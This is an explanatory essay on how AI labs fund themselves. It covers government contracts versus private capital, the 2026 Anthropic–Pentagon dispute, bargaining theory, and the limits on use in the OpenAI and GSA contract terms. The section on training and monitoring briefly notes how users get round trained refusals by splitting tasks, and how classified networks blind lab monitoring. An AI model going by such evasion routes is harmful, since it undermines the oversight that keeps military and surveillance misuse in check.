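# Government contracts or private capital: how AI companies should fund themselves

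## The sources of money and the positions on them

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, earn money by selling access to the models to businesses, individual users and public bodies. They also raise money from investors and lenders, because building and running the models has usually cost more than customers paid. Governments are both customers, through contracts, and investors, through state-owned funds.

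The technology industry has long argued over whether such a company should take government contracts. The question is most acute for a safety-minded lab, meaning a developer whose founding purpose or charter includes reducing the risks of AI and which has published limits on its own conduct. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, is the usual example. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025, and still commonly called the Pentagon) failed to agree on how the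 military could use Claude, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute made it a practical question whether a company of this kind would do better to avoid public contracts and rely on private money.

### What a customer buys and what an investor buys

A government contract is an agreement to sell goods or services to a public body, so the payment is revenue, as it would be from a private customer. The contract gives the public body no ownership of the company, however large the sum. When a ministry or a bank buys a year of access to Claude, neither side owes the other anything once the year is over.

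Investors provide money in exchange for a claim on the company itself. Shareholders own a fraction of the company, often with voting rights, while lenders are owed repayment with interest. Some notes start as loans and later convert into shares. Unlike a customer's claim, the amount owed on these notes can grow with the company's valuation. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it was a non-cash accounting charge on instruments that can convert into shares. Anthropic's valuation had risen, which increased what it owed these investors.

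Foundations and research agencies give grants for a stated purpose and, unlike government customers or private investors, receive neither a service nor equity in return. University laboratories depend on grants, but no company training the largest models could do so at present costs.

The investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round are a fair sample of who supplies private capital. The company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, so the investors got about 6.7% of the company. Anthropic (2026) named Sequoia Capital, Altimeter and two other investment firms as leaders of the round and listed many other fund managers. These included GIC and Temasek, which invest for the state of Singapore, and MGX, which Abu Dhabi's government backs. All three are sovereign funds, meaning investment funds that a state owns, or close to it. A company could therefore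 turn down every government contract and still have governments among its shareholders.

Others on the list are strategic investors, which are also the company's suppliers, customers or rivals. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, invested $5 billion in the round, and the chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part. Strategic investors mostly hold non-voting Anthropic shares, so a company can own part of another without a formal say in its decisions. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26.0 billion of these shares when Anthropic (2026) listed on Nasdaq in November.

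Public money can also come as loans. *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies* (Hays, 2024) reports that the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital had $984 million to lend for fiscal 2024, though the office meant the loans for fields like robotics and chip fabrication.

### Why a contract cannot stand in for an investment

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most a contract can pay out, and actual payments may be far lower. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes. The Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to it, according to the official notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025). Less than a year later, Anthropic raised 325 times the ceiling in a single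 private funding round.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or roughly $49 million a day. At that rate, the full $200 million contract would have covered these costs for four days, and the sum that the Pentagon committed at the start would have covered them for a little under an hour.

The timing of contract payments matters as well as their size, because an agency pays for work as the company delivers it, while a developer has to pay for chips and data centres long before it has a model to sell. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing and took in $1.16 billion from all its customers. Investors covered the difference, since customers had no reason to pay for more than the service they were buying.

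That gap has since narrowed a great deal. Computing took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, counted $131 billion still in hand out of $141 billion raised, and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year. On those figures, Anthropic needs investors to back its long-term commitments rather than to cover its current bills. The New York Times, in a tally that The Indian Express cites, put Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807 billion over the coming decade, some of it conditional. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), one of those agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which is about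 fifteen times the Pentagon ceiling.

The $200 million figure understates what governments can spend. In July 2025 Palantir, a data-analysis company that has sold to the military for years, signed a $10 billion agreement with the US Army that combined 75 existing contracts. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems. Both figures come from *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* (Dubach, 2026), a blog essay arguing that defence money will draw in AI developers whatever their ethics. The essay compares the request with the previous year's AI budget of $1.8 billion and calls it a sevenfold jump, but the newer figure also includes autonomous systems, so the two may not count the same things. Even if one developer had received the whole request, it would have been about a fifth of Anthropic's May round.

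So contracts can't replace capital, but they can affect how easily a company raises it. Erica Brescia, a partner at the venture firm Redpoint, told Hays that defence contracts offer large yearly sums and "long-term opportunities for growth", which investors like to see. A dispute with the government could in principle make raising capital harder. When the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon failed, Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) warned that the dispute endangered everything the company had raised from more than 200 investors. But the dispute did not frighten investors off, and three months later Anthropic raised about as much again in a single round.

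### From public to private money

American military research budgets paid for much of the groundwork of modern computing, including semiconductors and the internet. By 2018, however, Axios' *A power shift in AI funding may hobble the U.S* reported that the large majority of AI funding in the United States came from private investors. Will Carter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Axios that such investors want results within about three years, which he considered too short for meaningful advances. He was wrong about their patience, since Anthropic has made a net loss every year since its founding in 2021 and investors have kept funding it. The expense of AI then sent companies back towards the state. Hays found in late 2024 that the leading developers, under pressure to show a return on enormous investments, were pursuing defence work that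 they had treated as taboo a few years before.

### Four positions on government work

A usage policy is a developer's rules for how customers may use its model. Anthropic's red lines are the two uses it refused to allow the Pentagon: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. "All lawful uses" is a contract term that lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it.

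The simplest position is to decline government contracts. The best-known refusals date from 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after a revolt by its employees. Two smaller companies, the facial-recognition firm Kairos and Affectiva, then said they would avoid such contracts too. These refusals covered military work and police surveillance, not all government business, and Google said openly that it would still work with the military on other things. The big developers did not hold to this position. Meta and OpenAI at first barred military use of their models but later lifted the ban. Google deleted its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which included weapons, in February 2025, and accepted one of the Pentagon's $200 million awards that July.

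A safety-minded lab that declined government contracts would give up little money at present, but it would lose more in other ways. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) quotes the founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus, which lists government work in child services, social security administration and cybersecurity. A blanket refusal would end all of that as well as the weapons work. Other suppliers could then take the contracts. The government would also still regulate the lab. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched off both models for every customer until the department relented.

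The opposite course is to accept the work on the government's terms, and its clearest advocate is the government itself, as the customer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who supplies the Department of War "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His list is wider than Anthropic's two red lines, so the two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. President Trump treated the dispute as a matter of authority, accusing the company of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

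It is harder to say which AI developers hold this second position. People often cite OpenAI as the company that accepted the government's terms, because it reached a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. But according to Dubach, OpenAI professed much the same limits as Anthropic. It relied on its control of the technical safeguards and of where the models run, while Anthropic wanted explicit restrictions on use. A lab that accepts the government's terms keeps the contract and the access, but it could lose its published limits, at least for that customer, and with them much of its reason for existing separately from its rivals. It may also lose staff, as Google did in 2018.

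Anthropic accepts government contracts with conditions. It sells to the federal government, many state governments and US allies, including for intelligence collection, and insists only that its usage policy still apply when the customer is a government. It risks losing the contract if the government rejects this condition. It also risks losing sales to government contractors, because a finding that Anthropic is a supply chain risk lets the government bar them from using its products. The government made two such findings under different laws. A California court struck one down in August 2026, and a federal appeals court upheld the other in September, a ruling that Anthropic has challenged (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

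Last, a company could accept government work but limit its share of revenue, so that losing any one agency would not hurt much. No large AI developer has announced such a cap, and the case for one rests mostly on the example of companies without it. Lockheed Martin gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts and Palantir 53.7%, by Dubach's figures. SpaceX told prospective investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Palantir's share fell from 58.2% in 2021 as its commercial sales grew, which contradicts Dubach's view that the share only goes up, a "one-way revenue ratchet".

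A lab that capped the share of its revenue that comes from government would give up growth in a large market. The cap would protect it against the loss of government contracts, but not against other government action. The terms of the work it did accept could be as sweeping as before. Anthropic, which gets less than 1% of its revenue from government agencies, was already well under any cap a cautious board might have picked when the Pentagon acted against it.

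## How dependence on a funder becomes bargaining power

The Pentagon was able to pressure Anthropic even though government agencies supplied less than 1% of the company's revenue. In sociologists' and economists' accounts, bargaining power depends less on the size of a payment than on what each side would lose without the other and how easily each could replace the other.

### Need and alternatives

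Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group powerful without saying over whom. He treated power as a property of a relationship. One party depends on another more, the more it wants something the other can provide, and less, the more easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. The cost of switching counts too. Emerson then set the power of A over B equal to the dependence of B on A, and the other way round:

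P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

A company and its funder can have power over each other at the same time, and the one that depends less has the advantage. The company's dependence is how much it would lose if the funder withdrew, after it had done what it could to replace the money.

Emerson measured power by the resistance one party could overcome in the other, whether or not it ever tried. A contract can therefore run smoothly for months, with the customer's power showing only when it asks for something the company doesn't want to give. Emerson also thought power could extend beyond the subject it arose from. Someone who depends on a friend for affection, he wrote, might follow that friend into crime. Similarly, an agency that matters to a company as a software buyer could use that position to get something unrelated to software.

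He illustrated a shift in power with two children who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to do. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two friends now needs the other one less and slowly begins to get his way, though he is no stronger or cleverer than before. An AI developer is in the position of the left-out child when an agency approves a rival's model for the same work.

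Emerson identified four ways the weaker party can change the balance. It can stop wanting what the stronger party provides, as a lab does when it gives up on government work. It can find other sources, which for a lab means building up commercial sales. It can make itself more valuable to the stronger party. Or it can join with others to close off the stronger party's alternatives, as workers do in a union. AI developers would do this if several refused the same uses, so that an agency could not simply switch to another company.

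Emerson distinguished all of these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. A lab does this when it rewrites its usage policy to permit what a customer wants. It no longer minds the demand, but it depends on the customer as much as before and is "still vulnerable to new demands".

Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) applied Emerson's idea to companies and other organisations, an approach that became known as resource dependence theory. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, they considered how important a resource is, how few parties control it and who decides how to allocate it. They called a resource critical if the organisation could not keep functioning without it. Nienhüser's *Resource Dependence Theory* (2008) points out that such a resource may be a very small part of what the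 organisation spends.

This helps explain the puzzle of the 1%. Government money is not critical to Anthropic, but government permission can be. While the Commerce Department's export restrictions were in force, no customer's money could have made up for the missing permission. The theory also applies to private money. A developer with hundreds of investors depends little on any one of them, but if it gets most of its chips from one supplier, it depends a good deal on that supplier.

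Pfeffer and Salancik backed the theory with two studies of government influence. They asked Israeli managers how much profit they would give up to invest in a development area that the government had created, and managers whose firms sold more to the government said they would give up more. American defence contractors that depended more on the government gave more encouraging replies to women asking about jobs, at a time when the law required contractors to take affirmative action. Both results fit the theory, but the concessions were modest. Encouraging a job applicant is a much smaller concession than dropping a limit that a company was founded partly to uphold, so the studies are weak evidence of how a safety-minded lab would behave.

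Other evidence in Pfeffer and Salancik's book is weaker. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, note that the book's analyses of mergers and shared directors compare whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. For instance, the book reports that competitors often share board members, which US law has forbidden since 1914. This finding probably came from industry categories so broad that they grouped drug makers with paint makers. Wry et al. (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, take up the worry that the theory had turned into an "appealing metaphor". Nienhüser considers the theory well confirmed on the whole, but finds that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out when an organisation will comply with a demand and when it will resist.

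### Investments that suit one customer

Dependence can also grow after the two sides have signed a contract. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate this with a printing press. A printer installs a press for a publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it takes another $4,000, so the printer just breaks even. Once the press is in place, the best offer from anyone else is $3,500. The publisher can now claim that business is bad and push the price down towards $3,500, and the printer is better off accepting than switching customers. So $2,000 a day of the agreed price is at risk. Without a second publisher nearby, the amount at risk would be $3,000, because the printer's only alternative would be to move the press, which is worth $1,000 a day elsewhere.

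Economists call this the hold-up problem. The printer could have chosen among many customers before buying the press but has very few afterwards. *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), by the economist Oliver Williamson, had already described this change. A written contract gives only partial protection, because lawsuits are slow and expensive and the threat of a delay may win better terms even when it is plainly illegal.

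Some of what an AI developer spends on a government customer has little use elsewhere, such as the cost of getting staff through security clearance or installing a model on a classified network. But the model itself, unlike the press, can be sold to other customers. Anthropic can sell the same Claude to a bank the day after an agency cancels, so the part of its investment that an agency could hold up is small compared with the cost of training. A developer that built a special model or a data centre for one agency would be much closer to the printer's position.

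The printer can also hold up the publisher, since a newspaper without a press can't appear the next morning. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) applies this concern to armed forces, since a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal can change what they are able to do. According to the paper, Claude had been available to US intelligence and defence operations since late 2024 through a partnership with Palantir. Any unit that had built its work around Claude had made an investment specific to one supplier. This may be partly why the Pentagon fought so hard over a contract that was tiny by its standards.

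Unlike a publisher, a government can also change the rules. Klein and colleagues mention in a footnote that their argument applies to private investment in politically unstable countries, where an owner can't rely on the state to respect property rights. A company that supplies its own, stable government is safer than such an investor because it can go to court, but its customer still writes the regulations.

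### How two sides divide the gains

Bargaining theory puts numbers on these ideas. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) describes a woman who would sell her house for £50,000 or more and a man who would pay up to £70,000. Economists call the £20,000 difference the surplus, and if the two are equally impatient they will probably split it and settle on £60,000. Muthoo then supposes that the housing market might pick up while they are talking. Their deal would fall through, but she would make £3,000 by selling to somebody else and he would gain £7,000 on a different house. Neither will now accept less than that, so only £10,000 is left to bargain over. Splitting it evenly gives a price of £58,000, so he saves £2,000 because his alternative is better than hers.

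What each side is left with if negotiations fail is its fallback. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, published in 1950, proposed a general rule for such situations. The two sides should choose the division that makes the product of their gains, each measured from its own fallback, as large as possible. Miklánek, in *Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, gives the version for sides of unequal bargaining power. Applied to a firm and a government, it maximises

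(firm's share − firm's fallback)^β × (government's share − government's fallback)^(1 − β)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the firm's skill and staying power. If the two shares must add up to the total surplus, the product is largest when the firm gets its fallback plus a fraction β of whatever remains after both fallbacks:

firm's share = firm's fallback + β × (total surplus − both fallbacks)

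Suppose, for illustration, that a contract creates a surplus of 100 and the sides are evenly matched, so β is 0.5. If the talks fail, the firm gets 40, because its engineers can serve other customers, and the government gets 20, because no other model does the job well. Subtracting these amounts from the surplus leaves 40 to split, so the firm gets 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 from the contract.

Now the government clears two rival models for the same work, which raises its fallback to 45 and leaves only 15 to split. The firm gets its own fallback of 40 plus half of that 15, or 47.5. Its share has fallen even though it has done nothing wrong and its product is as good as before.

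Next, an official threatens to make it hard for the firm to sell to others if it refuses the terms. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier work to cover threats that worsen the other side's position if there is no deal. If the threat cuts the firm's fallback from 40 to 10, the firm gets 10 + 0.5 × 45 = 32.5, which is less than the 40 it could have had by walking away before the threat. The firm accepts terms it would once have refused, and the government doesn't have to carry out the threat.

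Each unit taken off the firm's fallback lowers its payoff from the deal by 1 − β, and each unit added to the government's fallback lowers it by β. A firm with no government revenue can still be vulnerable to this pressure, because the government can threaten its earnings elsewhere.

β depends mainly on patience. In Muthoo's account, the side that can wait longer gets the larger share. His example is Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before confronting the miners' union. Cash likewise lets a company wait, and Anthropic has plenty of it. Fear of risk lowers a side's share, so a firm that fears a breakdown in talks more than its customer does will settle for less.

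Muthoo divides fallbacks into outside options, which a party gets by leaving for good, and inside options, which it gets while the disagreement lasts. For an unhappy couple, divorce is the outside option and staying married without much cooperation is the inside option. In the alternating-offers model, where the two sides take turns proposing a deal, an outside option changes the result only if it beats what the party would get by staying. Two equally patient sides with 100 to divide would get 50 each. If a firm could get 40 by leaving and the government could get 45, the firm would still get 50, and cutting its 40 to 10 would make no difference. The formula with its falling shares applies when the fallbacks are what each side earns during the dispute. A threat that starts to hurt while the sides are still talking should therefore be worth much more than one that takes effect only after they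 part.

The formula also explains 2026 poorly, because it always predicts a deal when both sides could gain from one, and Anthropic and the Pentagon didn't reach one. Muthoo offers a possible explanation. Negotiators strengthen their position by making public promises that are hard to back out of, but if both sides do this and the promises conflict, the talks can collapse. Anthropic had published its limits on use, and the government publicly demanded that the company accept "all lawful use" by 5:01 p.m. on February 27, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts. Neither side could then back down without embarrassing itself. Alternatively, each side may simply have misjudged how much the other was willing to lose, which Muthoo also lists as a cause of failed bargaining.

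### What a refusal could cost in one year

Governments are unusually well placed to threaten a company's other business. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. A foreign bank might ignore a threat to one loan but not a threat to its loans, trade and access to payments together. Their model concerns foreign targets, and a domestic company has legal protections that a foreign one may lack. But a state can also have several relationships with a domestic company, as its customer, its regulator and a customer of its customers.

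A simple estimate of what refusing a government's terms costs therefore needs two parts. Let R be the company's annual revenue and s the share that comes from government. The company loses its government contracts, which are worth sR. Let k be the share of its private revenue that a hostile government could endanger, for example by putting pressure on contractors that use its products, and let q be the chance that the government does so. The expected loss over a year is then

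sR + qk(1 − s)R

In another illustrative example, a company has $60 billion in revenue and faces a government that retaliates half the time (q = 0.5) and can reach 5% of the company's private revenue (k = 5%).

| Government share of revenue (s) | Lost contracts | Expected loss of private revenue | Total | Indirect part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 100% |
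| 1% | $0.6 billion | $1.49 billion | $2.1 billion | 71% |
| 55% | $33 billion | $0.68 billion | $33.7 billion | 2% |

For the company that gets 1% of its revenue from government, most of the damage falls on private sales. Its expected loss is more than three times the value of its contracts, which averages two possible outcomes for the year. The company loses $0.6 billion if the government lets the matter drop and about $3.6 billion if it retaliates.

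The company that gets 55% of its revenue from the government is in roughly the position of a specialist defence supplier. Refusing a government demand would cost it more than half its revenue even if no one retaliated, so the government would hardly need to threaten anything else. The company would have to find other customers before it could credibly refuse anything.

The 71% depends heavily on k, the hardest figure to know in advance. A company can look up s in its accounts, but it can only guess at k until a government acts. With the other figures unchanged, the lost contracts would be the larger part of the loss if k were below about 2%. If k were 20%, the total loss would rise to $6.5 billion, 91% of it indirect.

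If the company with a 1% share avoids this problem by never selling to government, s falls to zero, as in the first row of the table, but k does not change and the company still has $1.5 billion of private revenue at risk. It also gives up $0.6 billion a year for certain to avoid losing the same amount in a dispute that might never happen.

The policy could still be worthwhile if it made retaliation less likely (lowered q). It might do so, since a company without a contract has no contract terms to quarrel over. But officials who badly want a model and can't buy it have a motive to get it by other means. We can't tell from the arithmetic which effect is larger, so a lab that declines government work purely to protect its independence seems to be relying on a guess about how officials will behave.

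### Effects the one-year estimate leaves out

The estimate covers one refusal in one year, but a company and a government usually deal with each other many times. Nienhüser, following Pfeffer and Salancik, warns that giving in makes further demands more likely, because others take past success as a sign that pressure works. The formula leaves out this risk, so a lab is wrong to compare a $2.1 billion loss from refusing with a loss of zero from accepting.

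Repeated dealing can also restrain the government. Klein and colleagues observe that businesses mostly keep their promises because they would lose future business by cheating. Similarly, if a government punishes one supplier, others may charge more or decline to work with it. That restraint is weaker when suppliers are competing hard to replace the one that left, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon suggests they were.

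The bargaining formula also leaves out cooperation, because it takes the surplus as fixed at 100 and only divides it. Gulati and Sytch (2007) distinguish one-sided dependence from joint dependence, where both sides rely heavily on each other. In their study of manufacturers and suppliers, joint dependence was associated with better results, partly because the two sides trusted each other and worked together more closely. A lab and an agency that rely on each other might likewise settle a disagreement over use without threats.

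Reputation could raise or lower the estimate. Some private customers may avoid a company that is fighting the government, and others may prefer one that keeps to its published rules. A company can also lose staff by refusing a contract or by accepting one, as when some Google employees resigned over its work on Project Maven.

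## What a government contract says about how a model may be used

The contract between a lab and an agency sets out how the agency may use the lab's model. Agencies often buy models through other companies, so the lab's own contract may not be the only one that matters.

### How an agency buys a model

US agencies make most purchases under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which sets rules for running competitions and for which clauses go in a contract. The Pentagon can also use an "other transaction" agreement, which Congress exempted from most of those rules to attract companies that don't usually sell to the military. The two sides can negotiate nearly every term, and a successful prototype can lead directly to a production contract. Anthropic's July 2025 award was one of these agreements.

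AI companies seem to like this arrangement. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis that appeared as a preprint in 2025, surveyed business decision-makers at AI companies of varying size and Pentagon experience, then interviewed some of them to find out why they answered as they did. The companies found the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its usual way of buying. They preferred a contract that was awarded quickly and could be negotiated and revised as the work went on, over one with fixed requirements and rules unknown in the commercial market. Bowne, who was serving in the US military at the time, concluded that the Pentagon should make more use of other transactions.

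The thesis records what managers said they wanted, and it predates the Pentagon's $200 million awards to the big developers by more than two years, so it can't show how much flexibility a lab would give up to keep a limit on use. Flexibility also helps both sides. If everything is open to negotiation, a lab can ask for its red lines and the department can ask for all lawful uses.

Even under the standard rules, a vendor of commercial software has a fairly strong position. The defence purchasing rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Contract clause*, as it stood in February 2026, has no standard clause on the government's rights in such software and leaves them to a licence agreement. A vendor can therefore write its usage policy into the licence, and the policy applies unless the department negotiates it away. The department's main advantage is that it can hold back further orders under the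 ceiling to press for new terms.

When an agency gets a model through intermediaries, it may have a contract only with the last company in the chain, and the lab's usage terms reach the agency only if each company passes them on. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* notes that Claude's route into defence work through Palantir also ran over Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *GSA’s New AI Clause*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its model through a standard online agreement that it can't negotiate, so it has little control over what the model's developer does.

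If a lab declines government contracts but lets its business customers use its model in products for public bodies, an agency can still get the model under a contract that the lab had no part in writing.

### Contract terms, training and monitoring

A lab can write a limit into the contract, train it into the model, or enforce it by watching how customers use the model.

A contract term can restrict a model's use by purpose and legal authority. It might let analysts search phone records in a foreign espionage case and forbid the same search when the targets are domestic protesters. But the term doesn't physically prevent a forbidden search, so someone has to discover the breach before the lab can complain, end the service or sue.

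A limit trained into a model takes effect immediately, because the model itself refuses the request, and it works on any network, whether or not the lab is monitoring use. However, the model has to judge from the text it is given. An analyst can paste in a list of phone numbers without explaining where they came from, and a user can split a forbidden task into steps that look harmless. The limit can also obstruct legitimate work, since a request to analyse a missile's weak points might come from someone trying to defend against it.

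Monitoring can catch misuse that a model would miss if it judged each request separately. A thousand ordinary-looking searches may add up to a surveillance programme, and only someone who sees all of them can notice it. Labs run classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block or flag some of them. Staff can review the flagged cases and suspend an account.

Classified work weakens monitoring the most. A classified network has no ordinary connection to the internet, and the requests are secret, so the lab's usual reviewers can't read them. A lab can install its classifiers inside the network and employ people with security clearances, but the agency still controls what those people may see. If they find something wrong, secrecy law may prevent them from telling most of their colleagues, let alone the public. The lab then relies largely on the customer to report its own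 breaches.

### Anthropic's exceptions and Claude Gov

In 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its public usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons. Those bans may help explain why the Pentagon's Emil Michael described Anthropic's refusals as going beyond its two red lines.

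In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it built for US national security agencies. It said the models refused less often when working with classified material. The change makes sense, because a model trained to be wary of secret documents would be of little use to an analyst who handles them all day. It also means that a lab can adjust a trained limit for one customer without changing its published policy. Outsiders who test the public Claude therefore learn only a limited amount about how the government version behaves.

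### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published part of its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, the day after reaching it. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the central term, which permits use "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". OpenAI accepted the phrase at the centre of Anthropic's dispute and relied on other provisions to limit it. Its three red lines were mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

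The contract wording on weapons is narrower than the red line. The department may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no rule requires human control, this sentence doesn't forbid the use. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force and for senior review of some weapons, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Likewise, the wording on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval.

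The original wording on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". This did not rule out monitoring under some constraint, and it was unclear whether information sold by data brokers would count as private. On 2 March, three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI announced additional wording. It bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

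The addition is an improvement because it covers more than existing law clearly does. American agencies have bought location data from brokers, though they would generally need a warrant to demand the same kind of data from a phone company. But words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave out Americans whose messages an agency collects while watching a foreigner. The new sentence also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and a government lawyer could argue that this limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal.

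According to OpenAI, the department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services without a new agreement. That assurance isn't in the additional contract language that OpenAI quoted, so it may be weaker than the terms that are.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical controls. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the surrounding safety software, and its cleared engineers and safety researchers take part in the work. These controls address the problem of monitoring on a classified network, and OpenAI says it can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". How well it can verify this depends on what its staff are allowed to see. The wording it published gives them no right to inspect logs or investigate suspicious use.

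OpenAI also argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep working after losing its connection, but less so for a weapon that stays connected and receives its targets from a model in a data centre. Protection would then have to come from the conditional contract wording, the safety software or the OpenAI staff involved.

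OpenAI claimed that, "based on what we know", its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. It also accused unnamed rivals of removing safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. Claude Gov's lower refusal rate partly fits that accusation, but refusing less often over classified documents is very different from having no safeguards. On the published evidence, OpenAI may have had better technical means of enforcing its limits than a lab relying on a usage policy alone, but its written ban on autonomous weapons was weaker than the one Anthropic wanted.

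The department may use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety software. The published paragraphs don't make clear whether OpenAI would break the agreement if that software blocked a lawful request.

### What a promise to follow the law adds

Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes OpenAI's guardrails as rooted in existing regulations and Pentagon policy. A government has to obey the law with or without a contract, so it is unclear what the guardrails add.

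These terms at least add another party that can object. People under secret surveillance rarely know about it and so can't easily go to court, whereas a supplier might find out. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated the terms. But it didn't publish a termination clause, and under standard federal contracts a supplier generally has to keep working while a dispute is settled. Other transaction agreements can set a different rule. The supplier also has to decide that the law has been broken, and government lawyers will usually have approved the activity beforehand.

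A contract could add much more if it held use to the law as it stood on the day of signing. OpenAI says its agreement does this, and that use must meet today's standards even if laws or policies later change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), two founders of a legal technology company, questioned that claim in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, pointing to the words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law".

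The published paragraphs give OpenAI's claim only limited support. They cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which identifies one version, but that sentence concerns testing autonomous systems before deployment. The sentence that limits the use of weapons mentions law, regulation and department policy without a date, which most naturally means whatever rules are in force at the time. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are parts of their names, and Congress has amended both many times. The agreement may fix the law more firmly in paragraphs that OpenAI didn't publish.

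Suppose the Pentagon dropped every requirement for human control over a certain type of weapon in 2028, and no other law required it. Unless OpenAI's contract froze the rules of 2026, its limit on using the company's models to direct that weapon would disappear along with the policy. The department can rewrite its own directives without asking Congress, so they are the part of the law a lab should be least willing to rely on. A red line written into the contract would still apply because it doesn't depend on any other rule.

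### The clause on "any lawful Government purpose"

The argument soon spread beyond the Pentagon. The General Services Administration, or GSA, buys for much of the federal government and runs large catalogues of pre-negotiated contracts. On 6 March 2026, a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, it released a draft clause for AI contracts. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* discusses the draft in the context of that dispute.

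GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose" for the life of the contract. Under the clause, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

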